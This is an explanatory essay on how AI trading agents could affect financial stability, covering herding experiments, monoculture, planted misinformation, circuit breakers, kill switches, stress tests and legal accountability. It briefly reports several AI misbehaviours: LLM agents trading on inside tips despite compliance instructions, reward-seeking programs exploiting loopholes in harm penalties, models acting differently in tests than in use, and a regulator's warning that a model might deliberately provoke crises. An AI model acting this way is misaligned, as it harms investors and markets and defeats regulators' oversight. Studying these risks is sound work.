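Copying other traders can be rational. Suppose a share is worth either £11 or £9 with equal probability, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy, so the third infers that both had good signals. His own signal is bad, which cancels one of theirs and leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth £11, so he values it at £10.40. If the price is still £10.00, he should ignore his signal and buy, and so should everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade. But if the price has risen to £10.69,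 the share's expected value given two good signals, he should sell. A price that adjusts properly therefore removes much of the reason to copy.

People copy others more than this reasoning justifies. In the US Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs do the same. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded on private signals and could see earlier trades, but replaced the professionals with four LLMs: two versions of Claude, one of Llama, and Amazon's Nova Pro.

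| | Professionals | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on private information | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions in a cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover different versions of the game. When the LLMs did disregard their own signals, they traded against the trend.

The LLMs relied too much on their own signals and too little on earlier trades, which contain useful information. Hansen and Lee then gave them guidance on how to maximise profit, which the professionals never had. With this guidance, the LLMs followed earlier trades when that was the best choice, though they were still reluctant to herd. A trading firm would surely tell its model to maximise profit in some form, so the results with guidance are probably the better guide to commercial use. Rational herding can still destabilise a market by concentrating sales in a short period.

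How rational the LLMs' decisions were also depended on how the signals were presented. The signals were colours, and when Hansen and Lee made red stand for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions.

In a run on a fund, investors can gain by copying others even when everyone knows the facts. A mutual fund pays departing investors at today's price, and may then have to sell hard-to-sell assets. The investors who stay bear the cost, so each one wants to leave if enough others will. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had Q-learning programs and LLMs act as investors in such a fund. Both left when the fund's assets were clearly weak and stayed when they were clearly strong. In between, theory allows either a full run or none. The Q-learners settled on a sharp cut-off and moved together. The LLMs formed different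 beliefs about what the others would do, even with identical prompts, so some left and some stayed.

Anand and colleagues then added a risk that the fund's investment would default. In theory this should not change the investors' behaviour, because they care only about the average return. The LLMs calculated the average and behaved as before, but the Q-learners left the fund far too often. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops a learner from trying the same thing again.

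A small example shows how it works. Leaving pays 1.0, while staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time, which averages 1.2. A Q-learner has correctly scored staying at 1.2 and gives each new result a weight of 0.2. After one default, its score for staying becomes

0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.96

This is less than 1.0, so the program leaves the next time. Because it now rarely stays, it rarely gets the good results that would correct the score. This bias towards leaving causes unnecessary runs. The learning programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's noisy market became too cautious in a similar way, which kept profits high.

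LLM investors were less prone to runs in this game but harder to predict. They became more consistent when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's assets instead of the exact facts. The signals gave them a common basis for guessing what the others would do, and they left the fund near the point theory predicts.

### Shared models and shared news

Monoculture is a bigger worry if different companies' models also behave alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that vary the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. It subtracts the part of each model's trading that the gap explains, then correlates the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

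Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Together, the two factors explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on how capability was measured. A single model's leftover trading had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could reduce this only to 0.010, which by the formula above implies a correlation of almost 0.5.

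The link between capability and agreement is weaker than the statistics make it look. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are far from independent. Weaker models probably also answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with everything. The leftover part includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, as the paper acknowledges, so capable models may agree partly because they read the same evidence correctly.

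Ross and colleagues next put LLMs into a simulated market of 100 rounds, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The more LLMs there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were LLMs, the average error was between 1.33 and 2.10, depending on the model. The LLMs' similarity made prices more accurate when their information was accurate.

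The result reversed when the LLMs all received the same misinformation. In every round, each LLM read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only LLMs, the average error was five to seven times that of random traders. Between 42% and 68% of the LLMs' orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This experiment is close to a worst case. The comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures whether LLMs follow instructions. It also had no trader who was both informed and sceptical. A real fund that knew the share was worth 120 would have bought from the LLMs at 90 and pushed the price back up. Planted news would have to fool nearly everyone with money to have such a lasting effect.

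Buying models from different companies, the obvious remedy for monoculture, may not make orders more varied. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) filled simulated markets with five agents from each of three small open-weight model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They kept the agents the same and changed only the wording of corporate news.

Mistral agents traded on 14% of their opportunities when layoffs were announced without an explanation, and on 75% when the announcement included one. They were a third of the agents in both cases, but their share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57%, so one of the three model families placed most of the orders. Across all the markets, the total went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

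The result for a second announcement, about new financing, was more reassuring. The wording again changed which agents traded, raising Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points, but the balance between buying and selling moved by only three orders because the families' reactions offset each other. To see which pattern was more common, Li and Bandyopadhyay ran a preregistered test on six further events, each with two independently worded versions. They added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to identical facts. The families' reactions mostly reinforced one another, and net buying fell in all twelve cases.

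The agents used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than a bank would buy, and in the first two experiments the market was too deep for their orders to move the price much. The study is therefore better evidence about how to measure diversity than about crashes. A supervisor who counts the models firms have installed could easily miss how concentrated their trading becomes on a particular day.

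### Risk limits and missing buyers

The problems discussed so far come from how models assess investments. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), an independent researcher's simulation of AI investment advisers for ordinary savers, suggests that risk rules matter more than these assessments for the market as a whole. Each simulated client has an agent that assesses 20 shares using one of a few LLMs. Many of the agents also follow a volatility target like the one above, or a rule that halves the client's exposure after a 15% loss. The underlying share returns come from 33 years of American data.

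The views were very similar. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, millions of clients' agents behave like about two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over many providers would raise that number to only 3.5, because different providers' models also produce similar views.

Yet this concentration hardly affected market-wide crashes. Kohli measures a crash as the five-day fall in the index, caused by the agents' own trading, that only 1% of periods exceed. Shared views mostly moved money from one share to another, which crowded individual shares but had little effect on the index. The crashes came from risk rules that made many agents sell on the same day. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days.

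Changing the rules also reduced the crash measure far more than changing the models did. Combining varied risk settings, slower selling and a brake on agents' total trading cut it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients, while using more providers had no effect (+0.2%). Varying the risk settings helped most when agents used volatility targets, because they then reached their limits at different times.

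Views mattered so little partly because Kohli assumed that agents could only tilt a portfolio slightly around a fixed long-term mix, which typically moved its return about 0.8% a year away from that mix's. Shared views would be much more dangerous if an adviser could tell every client to sell all their shares. The risk rules in the model don't require AI, since a spreadsheet could apply them. Before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that sold as prices fell. AI could give millions of small investors such a rule, with an agent checking it every day.

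An LLM may also sell when prices fall without a rule telling it to. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that 400 agents whose model tended to do this deepened a crash in a simulated market from 9.2% to 17.3%, even though nobody had attacked or misinformed them.

There is much less evidence about the withdrawal of liquidity. Ross and colleagues' market maker quotes the same 0.5% spread whatever happens. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's first two experiments, the order book holds a large stock of orders from the start, and in their later test a liquidity provider follows a set rule for responding to the market. In Kohli's model, a formula reduces liquidity as volatility rises. None of these markets contains an AI market maker that can decide to withdraw.

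That omission is serious because a learning market maker has an incentive to withdraw in a crisis. When prices fall fast, every purchase adds to a losing position, so a program rewarded for profit does best by cancelling all its buy orders. Human market makers face the same incentive and have often acted on it. But some stay to keep a client or protect their reputation, whereas a program will stay only if its designer has built in a reward for doing so.

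### Why the experiments disagree

Hansen and Lee's Federal Reserve paper suggests that LLMs can calm markets, while Ross and colleagues and Wang and Saxena show them destabilizing a market. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the information the agents received. Hansen and Lee drew a separate signal for each trader, so the traders had different evidence even if their models reasoned identically, whereas Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same evidence. An LLM that trusts its own information and ignores the crowd would do well in the first experiment, but it would do badly in the second if all the agents had read the same false report.

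The studies also compare AI with different baselines. Hansen and Lee use professionals, Ross and colleagues use traders who act at random, Anand and colleagues use economic theory, and Kohli uses an older kind of automated adviser. Only Hansen and Lee's comparison is directly relevant to what happens when LLMs replace people. But it covers only herding, and the two Claude models and one Llama model they tested are now well out of date.

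The type of AI also matters. Default risk affected the Q-learners but not the LLMs, because bad results shape a Q-learner's later choices, whereas an LLM works from averages. A finding about "AI investors" is therefore of limited use to a regulator unless it specifies the type.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026). The project will build a simulated market in which LLM-based portfolio managers and managers that follow fixed rules allocate money under the same conditions. It aims to find out how the LLMs interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results, and Business Quarter still described it as work in progress in late November.

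The comparison with rule-based managers is useful because it could show whether LLMs add to the feedback that older rules already cause. But portfolio managers decide what to hold, usually over days or longer, so the project is unlikely to reveal much about market makers that cancel orders in milliseconds. The project will also be another simulation, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, describes such simulations as better suited to generating hypotheses than to proving them.

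### What officials have concluded

British officials have published the most detailed assessments. Hall (2024) asked in *Monsters in the deep?* whether AI models could harm financial stability. The Financial Policy Committee, of which he is a member, took up the question in April 2025. It thought that AI could make markets more efficient, but that firms might take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said that a highly autonomous model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. That would be closer to manipulation than to any of the four mechanisms.

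These were warnings about the future. Six months later, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding and closer links between important sectors, such as trading in UK government bonds, as things to monitor.

By 2026 the Bank was testing the risk as well as monitoring it. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's Sarah Breeden told the Treasury Committee in April that the tests would focus on "herding". Her later explanation fits monoculture better. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) quotes her as saying in June that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same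 way to similar prompts. The difference matters for the tests because agents that never look at each other's trades would pass a test for herding but could still all sell at once.

Hall returned to the subject in "Principals and Agents", a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance on 11 November 2026, published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. According to Jakubowski's summary, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. The experiments provide little evidence about the threat to liquidity.

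In its next assessment, on 26 November, the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter. It still considered the use of agents limited, but it was now concerned with savings as well as trading. If customers' agents moved deposits and investments much faster than customers do now, banks and regulators would have less time to react to a shortage of cash. The committee noted that this could happen even if each agent worked as intended.

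Anand and colleagues studied a game with this same structure, which they say also applies to bank runs. Their results suggest that the type of agent would matter a great deal. LLMs that disagree about what others will do might cause a partial run, while programs that had learned from past losses might all withdraw their money from a sound bank.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics can point out that traders with the same forecast often act on it differently. One fund buys on good news, another sells to take its profit, and a market maker sells to whoever is buying. A pension fund and a hedge fund with identical models also have different mandates, clients and time horizons.

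Total orders can vary much less when traders react to the same forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the 100 traders share a forecast, and any two traders' orders have a correlation of 0.3 if they react in the same direction and −0.3 if they react in opposite directions. By the variance formula, the standard deviation of the total is 55 if all 100 react in the same direction, 34 if they split 80 to 20, 14 if they split 60 to 40, and 8.4 if they split evenly. The last figure is lower than it would be if their orders were uncorrelated. Li and Bandyopadhyay's financing announcement is a small example of such offsetting.

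Firms also have a reason to use different models from their rivals. If every rival uses the same model, the price already reflects its forecasts, and nobody can profit from them. But Ross and colleagues point out that each firm wants the most capable model it can get, and there are few of those. Firms may resolve this conflict by adapting the same model to their own data. None of these studies measured how much that would reduce the correlation between firms' trades.

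Very few regulated firms give any AI agent broad autonomy, which is another good reason for calm. Markets can also crash without learned models, as they did in 1987. People herd too, and in the one experiment that compared them with LLMs, people herded more.

The case is convincing for ordinary days and the present level of use. It is weaker in a crisis, when differences in mandate matter less. A fund that normally buys when others sell must also sell once its losses reach a limit or a lender demands its money back. The split then moves from 60–40 towards 100–0 just as the orders become larger. Kohli's simulation supports this, since agents with different risk tolerances and views of the market still sold together when the rules required it.

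It is also weaker for ordinary savers than for institutions, because savers have similar aims, don't build their own models, and often use the same chatbot. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. Far fewer let an agent trade, but the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The total invested is probably still small. If the average account holds $20,000, which is a guess, the total is $3 billion, a small fraction of what the selling formulas controlled in 1987, when the whole market was much smaller.

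However, AI agents with a small share of the market may still cause disproportionately large losses. In Kohli's model, crash losses rise roughly with the square root of the agents' share, because the first large sales move the price the most. If that relationship holds for small shares, agents with 1% of the market would cause about a third of the losses they would cause with 10%.

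## Safeguards for the whole market: trading halts, kill switches and stress tests

A firm can switch off its own program, but it cannot see whether other firms are selling for the same reason. Exchanges and regulators therefore have tools that work on many firms at once, such as halting trading, simulating a crisis and supervising the technology companies that the firms share. The current American rules on halts are mainly a response to a crash in 2010 that lasted about half an hour.

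### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. US shares had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Buy orders for the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The crash then unfolded as follows:

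1. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts, building up a holding of about 3,300. At 2:41 they began to sell too, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.
3. They then traded mostly with each other. In 14 seconds they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holding rose by only about 200.
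4. By 2:45:28 only $58 million of buy orders remained, and the price had dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover.
5. Many individual shares kept falling because market makers had withdrawn. Sell orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder orders at absurd prices that market makers posted to satisfy a duty to quote. Accenture, a consultancy whose shares had been trading at around $40, changed hands for one cent.

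The Dow was down 9.2% at its lowest and closed down 3.2%. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were at least 60% away from their earlier level.

The fund's program was a fixed-rule algorithm that treated trading volume as a sign of liquidity. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but in this case traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. If such trading doubles volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 4,500 contracts a minute to 9,000, even though there are no new buyers.

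The fund's share of the blame is still disputed. The Chicago exchange defended the fund's order as a small part of the day's trading. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, also had large sell orders in the E-mini's order book that day. Using records of every account's trades, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in 2017 that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. These traders had never been willing to hold many contracts for long, but this mattered only once everyone else wanted to sell.

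A learned model could repeat the fund's mistake. Its training data would give it little basis for distinguishing volume from liquidity if the two rose together on nearly every day.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, dating from the 1987 crash. It required a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 pm even that would not have stopped trading. The present version took effect in 2013 and measures the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close:

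| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. In the Flash Crash the S&P 500 fell about 8.6%, so the current rule would have halted trading.

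A system called limit up-limit down sets price bands for individual shares. For large companies the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $40.00, nobody may trade below $38.00 or above $42.00. Suppose a faulty program fills every buy order down to $38.00 and still has 60,000 shares to sell. If the lowest offer stays at $38.00 for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and collects orders for an auction. Buyers offer to take 20,000 shares at $39.50, 30,000 at $39.20 and 50,000 at $38.80. The highest price at which all 60,000 shares can be sold is $38.80, so everyone trades at that price. Without the pause, the program might have sold to a stub quote at one cent.

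EU law requires each exchange to be able to halt trading after a large price move, but lets the exchange choose its own thresholds. Neither the EU as a whole nor the UK has an equivalent of the 7% rule.

Circuit breakers suit AI trading quite well because they respond to the price, so an exchange doesn't have to know whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model sent the orders. But a halt does nothing about the cause of the selling. If several funds' LLMs have misread a company's routine announcement as a sign of fraud, they may read it the same way 15 minutes later. The halt helps only if someone at each fund uses the time to check what the agent is doing, or if the company clarifies the announcement.

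Halts in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With so many shares paused, traders could not tell what the baskets were worth, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. An AI trading system trained on days without pauses would have had the same difficulty, and would probably have been worse than the traders at detecting that something was wrong.

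### The rush to sell before a halt

The best-known objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the fall they are meant to stop. If traders fear that a halt will lock them in, they sell early and push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

Suppose an index fund closed at $100 yesterday and is now at $93.50, just above the 7% threshold. A trader must sell today. If there is no halt, she expects to get $94.50 by waiting. If there is one, she expects $91.00 afterwards. With a probability *q* of a halt, waiting is worth

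94.50 − 3.50q

which is more than $93.50 only if *q* is below about 0.29. At *q* = 0.2 she waits. But if other traders' sales raise *q* to 0.4, waiting is worth only $93.10, so she sells as well and makes a halt more likely still.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell to the second threshold within ten minutes of reopening after the halt. Three days later the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening and blamed a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell as prices approach a threshold. But the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to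 sell before the market closed for the day.

The American experience is more favourable. Trading halted on four days in March 2020 after the index fell 7%, and a working group of exchanges and market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, on three of those days the index reached the threshold within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt. The fall on 16 March is more informative, because the index closed 12% down without reaching the next threshold at 13%. In Taiwan, where single shares had daily price limits, Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one.

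The magnet effect therefore looks like a serious problem where thresholds are close together and a modest one under the American rules. AI trading could strengthen it. A reinforcement-learning system that loses reward whenever a halt leaves it with unsold shares will learn to sell before the 7% threshold is reached, and so will rivals trained in similar simulators. Few of the traders in these studies were learned models, so how large the effect would be with AI traders is still uncertain. Exchanges could get some evidence by running such systems in a simulated market with different thresholds.

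### A kill switch for faulty models

In *Agents of change*, a speech at Sintra in June 2026, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need new guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a design. She argued more broadly that a regulator must now consider both whether each firm uses its models properly and whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what models do.

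Trading firms already have kill switches that cancel their own orders. A market-wide version would have to identify the faulty model, which is much harder than measuring a price. Five funds selling because a model misread an announcement look much like five funds selling on bad news. The regulator could look for concentration instead, for example a sharp fall in which most of the sales depend on one LLM. EU rules help a little, since exchanges keep a code for the algorithm behind each order. But each firm assigns its own codes, so the codes don't show when several firms' algorithms use the same LLM. Someone would have to keep a register linking the codes to the underlying models and compare it with live orders, because Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments suggest that a model's share of trading can change completely from one announcement to the next.

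It is also unclear who should press the switch. An exchange could act within milliseconds but sees only its own order book. Regulators see more, but their emergency powers are slow. The SEC can suspend all trading on an American exchange only after notifying the President, who may object. National regulators in the EU can restrict a type of financial activity, but must give other authorities at least 24 hours' notice even in urgent cases. In the Flash Crash, less than 14 minutes passed between the fund's first sale and the five-second pause. The company that provides the LLM could cut off access in seconds, but it has no duty to financial markets, and the cutoff could also affect customers who have nothing to do with those markets. The most workable arrangement is probably for regulators to agree on a trigger in advance, exchanges to apply it automatically, and people to decide when to restart.

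Stopping a model can also make the fall worse, if market makers use the same model as sellers. Suppose buyers will take £10 million of shares for each 1% fall in price, and £12 million of sell orders arrive. The price falls 1.2%. One model is behind half of the sales and 70% of the buy orders. Switching it off leaves £6 million of sales but only £3 million of buying for each 1%, so the price falls 2%. In general, if the model accounts for a share *s* of the sales and *b* of the buy orders, the switch multiplies the fall by

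(1 − s) / (1 − b)

and helps only if *s* is larger than *b*. If the model were behind 30% of the buy orders, the fall would shrink to about 0.86%.

In a real crash, *b* would probably drop as market makers withdrew, so the switch would do less harm if used later, but much of the damage would already have been done. Blocking only the model's sales wouldn't solve the problem, because a market maker that can buy but not sell will soon cancel its buy orders. A halt for everyone avoids the problem because nobody has to trade in a half-empty order book, and trading reopens with an auction. A targeted switch therefore has a fairly narrow use, against a model that many sellers and few market makers rely on.

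### Public-policy goals in a program's reward

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public-policy goals. For a reinforcement-learning system, this would mean changing the reward from *r* to

r − λh

where *h* measures harm to the market and λ sets how much the harm counts. Suppose a market maker expects to lose £40 for every minute it keeps its buy orders in a falling market, and nothing if it cancels them. A penalty of £50 for each minute without buy orders would make it stay.

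Somebody has to bear the £40, a problem regulators have also faced with human-run firms. Under EU rules, a firm that follows a market-making strategy must sign an agreement to quote for at least half of the trading day. But extreme volatility can release it from this duty just when other traders most need its orders. Firms could demand lower exchange fees in return for staying through such periods, or leave the business.

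The harm also has to be defined so that a program can't easily avoid the penalty while still causing the harm. The stub quotes of 2010 met the duty to quote but were useless to anyone who needed to sell, so later that year the SEC approved rules requiring market makers to quote near the current price. People came up with those quotes, and a program that tries millions of actions in search of reward would be at least as likely to find such a loophole. A standard penalty would also add to the monoculture it was supposed to offset if it led every agent to stop buying at the same level of volatility.

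LLM agents pose a different problem because their goals come partly from written instructions. In insider-dealing experiments by Onyame and colleagues, agents under heavy pressure often traded on an inside tip even when their instructions stressed compliance. An instruction to consider financial stability would probably be even less effective because it is much vaguer.

### Markets without a central exchange

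These halts are all designed for trading on an exchange. Many bonds, currencies and derivatives instead trade over the counter, where a buyer asks one or more dealers for a price. Private loans and stakes in private companies trade even less often. At the same forum, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could make these assets trade as fast as those in liquid markets, without those markets' protections. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) says that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets.

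Trading halts are hard to apply to an over-the-counter market, which has no single order book to freeze and often no public price against which to measure a 7% fall. Dealers can also withdraw liquidity without cancelling any orders, by not answering requests for quotes.

In September 2022, the British government bond market had no trading halt available to stop a spiral of forced selling. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell them to meet demands for cash, and each round of sales lowered prices and led to more demands. The Bank of England stepped in instead and bought £19.3 billion of bonds over 13 working days. That worked, but it put public money at risk, and a central bank can't do it for every asset. If AI agents made such a spiral run in an hour, the Bank would also have much less time to prepare.

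### Stress tests of the whole system

A stress test estimates what would happen in a crisis, ordinarily to a single bank. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in November 2024, covered about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms together. The firms described how they would respond to a severe ten-day market shock. The Bank worked out how their responses would affect one another, then asked the firms how they would respond to those effects. Some funds had counted on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which no test of a single firm would have revealed. A second exercise, on private equity and private credit, began in December 2025.

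Firms answered those questions from the judgement of their managers, who may not know what a learned model would do. But firms can run their models, so the Bank could connect many firms' agents to a simulated market and watch them respond to each other. Breeden told the Sintra audience that AI should transform how the Bank carries out such exercises, and Project Logos is an early step towards that.

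A single run would prove little, since an LLM may act differently each time. If a combination of agents causes a crash in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 37% chance of showing no crash (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Firms would also have to let someone else run models that they regard as trade secrets. Breeden acknowledged that some models also behave differently in tests than in use.

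Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the authorities were moving too slowly. In its January 2026 report it recommended that the Bank and the FCA conduct "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks. In her April reply, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and described three pieces of work: scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and core markets, AI scenarios in tests of cyber and operational resilience, and simulations of trading agents with international partners. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

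This answers the criticism that the Bank was only waiting, but it does not fully meet the recommendation. Only the simulations deal with how trading agents behave, and they don't test the agents that firms use. Starting with simulations is defensible because so few such agents are used in trading at present. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, took a similar view. Reuters quoted her as pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle", though only to some extent.

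### Shared providers of cloud services and AI

Hillier criticised the Treasury more strongly. Since January 2025 it had been able to place important suppliers under direct oversight as critical third parties, but by April 2026 it had named none. She called this "apparent inertia". Her committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers in the regime by the end of the year. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a cloud infrastructure outage that affected numerous financial firms in October 2025 had shown the risk.

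The Treasury has since designated nine critical third parties. The first four designations, announced in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, took effect on 13 July. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that five more followed on 17 November. The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and its supervisors published their *List of designated CTPPs* (ESMA, 2025) in November 2025.

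| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities |
| Number designated | 9 | 19 |
| On both lists (some through different subsidiaries) | Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | The same five |
| Others | BlackRock, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 | 14 more, including Accenture, IBM, SAP and LSEG Data and Risk |
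| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

So the Committee got its cloud providers, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft narrow that gap by selling access to AI models through their clouds, but British oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, and those may not include the models. The gap matters more as firms buy more of their AI from outside suppliers. Third-party AI has reached 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, according to the survey by the Bank and the FCA (Wraight, 2026).

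The EU may fill the gap first. On 2 December 2026, officials at a Paris conference indicated that DORA oversight could extend to specialist AI developers, according to *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026). How much control this would bring is less certain. Most leading developers are American, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about the regulators' power over cloud providers even where the list names an EU subsidiary.

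Both regimes also focus on resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers from failure. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes oversight as assessing each provider's risk management and governance. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) similarly limits oversight to the resilience of services to UK financial firms, which remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. An LLM that ran without interruption but gave a hundred funds the same wrong reading of an announcement would therefore pass both regimes' checks.

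Resilience still matters for trading because an outage would work like an accidental kill switch. If market makers' agents all depended on one provider and it failed while prices were falling, their buy orders could disappear together, reducing liquidity as calculated above. Designation gives regulators the power to ask a provider how it would prevent this. A market maker can protect itself sooner with a simple fixed-rule program that takes over its quotes when the model stops responding.

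## Who is accountable for what a model does to prices

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices briefly fell.

Asking who was accountable for the fall could mean asking who caused it, who was legally liable, who had to answer to regulators, or who had to compensate investors. The trader's error and the algorithm's sales caused it. The bank was legally liable for weak controls, not for manipulation, and two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. It also had to explain the episode to them and repair its controls, as it would have had to even if it had broken no rule. The fines went to the state, and the regulators ordered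 no compensation for investors who had sold at the low prices.

That case at least began with a person's mistake. When a learned model chooses the orders, there may be no person who made a mistake, and more companies have contributed to the result.

### What each party owes

The trading firm has the most duties. Under RTS 6, a firm that buys its software from a supplier is still fully responsible for meeting the standard and must understand the software well enough to do so. The EU and UK bans on market abuse also apply to companies directly, so a regulator doesn't have to find a guilty employee first.

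In the United States, a company is usually liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and the Supreme Court extended this principle to crimes in 1909. But the principle applies only if an employee was at fault, and when a program has learned to misbehave, there may be no such employee. Duties to supervise help to some extent. Under the main securities statute, the SEC can punish a broker for poor supervision only if someone it supervised broke the law. The CFTC's Rule 166.3 doesn't depend on any other violation, so a registered futures firm could break it just by failing to monitor a learning system.

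A broker that lets clients send orders through its connection to an exchange must filter those orders. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires the broker to set credit and order limits, keep them under its own control and have its chief executive certify them every year. EU rules also make the broker responsible for these clients' compliance with MiFID II and the exchange's rules. India's 2025 rules go further for retail investors by treating a company that supplies trading algorithms through a broker's software connection as the broker's agent and requiring the broker to handle investors' complaints.

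Exchanges must reject orders outside set limits and be able to halt trading and cancel trades, but they rarely pay damages for doing this badly. In 2005 an American appeals court held that Nasdaq was immune from a lawsuit over cancelled trades because it had been acting as a regulator.

Financial law places few duties on the developer of a model. A developer can be liable for knowingly helping someone commit an offence, but this is hard to prove. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar with helping the spoofer Navinder Sarao, for whom Thakkar's company had written a program. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and the prosecutors dropped them. The EU's new product-liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for trading losses.

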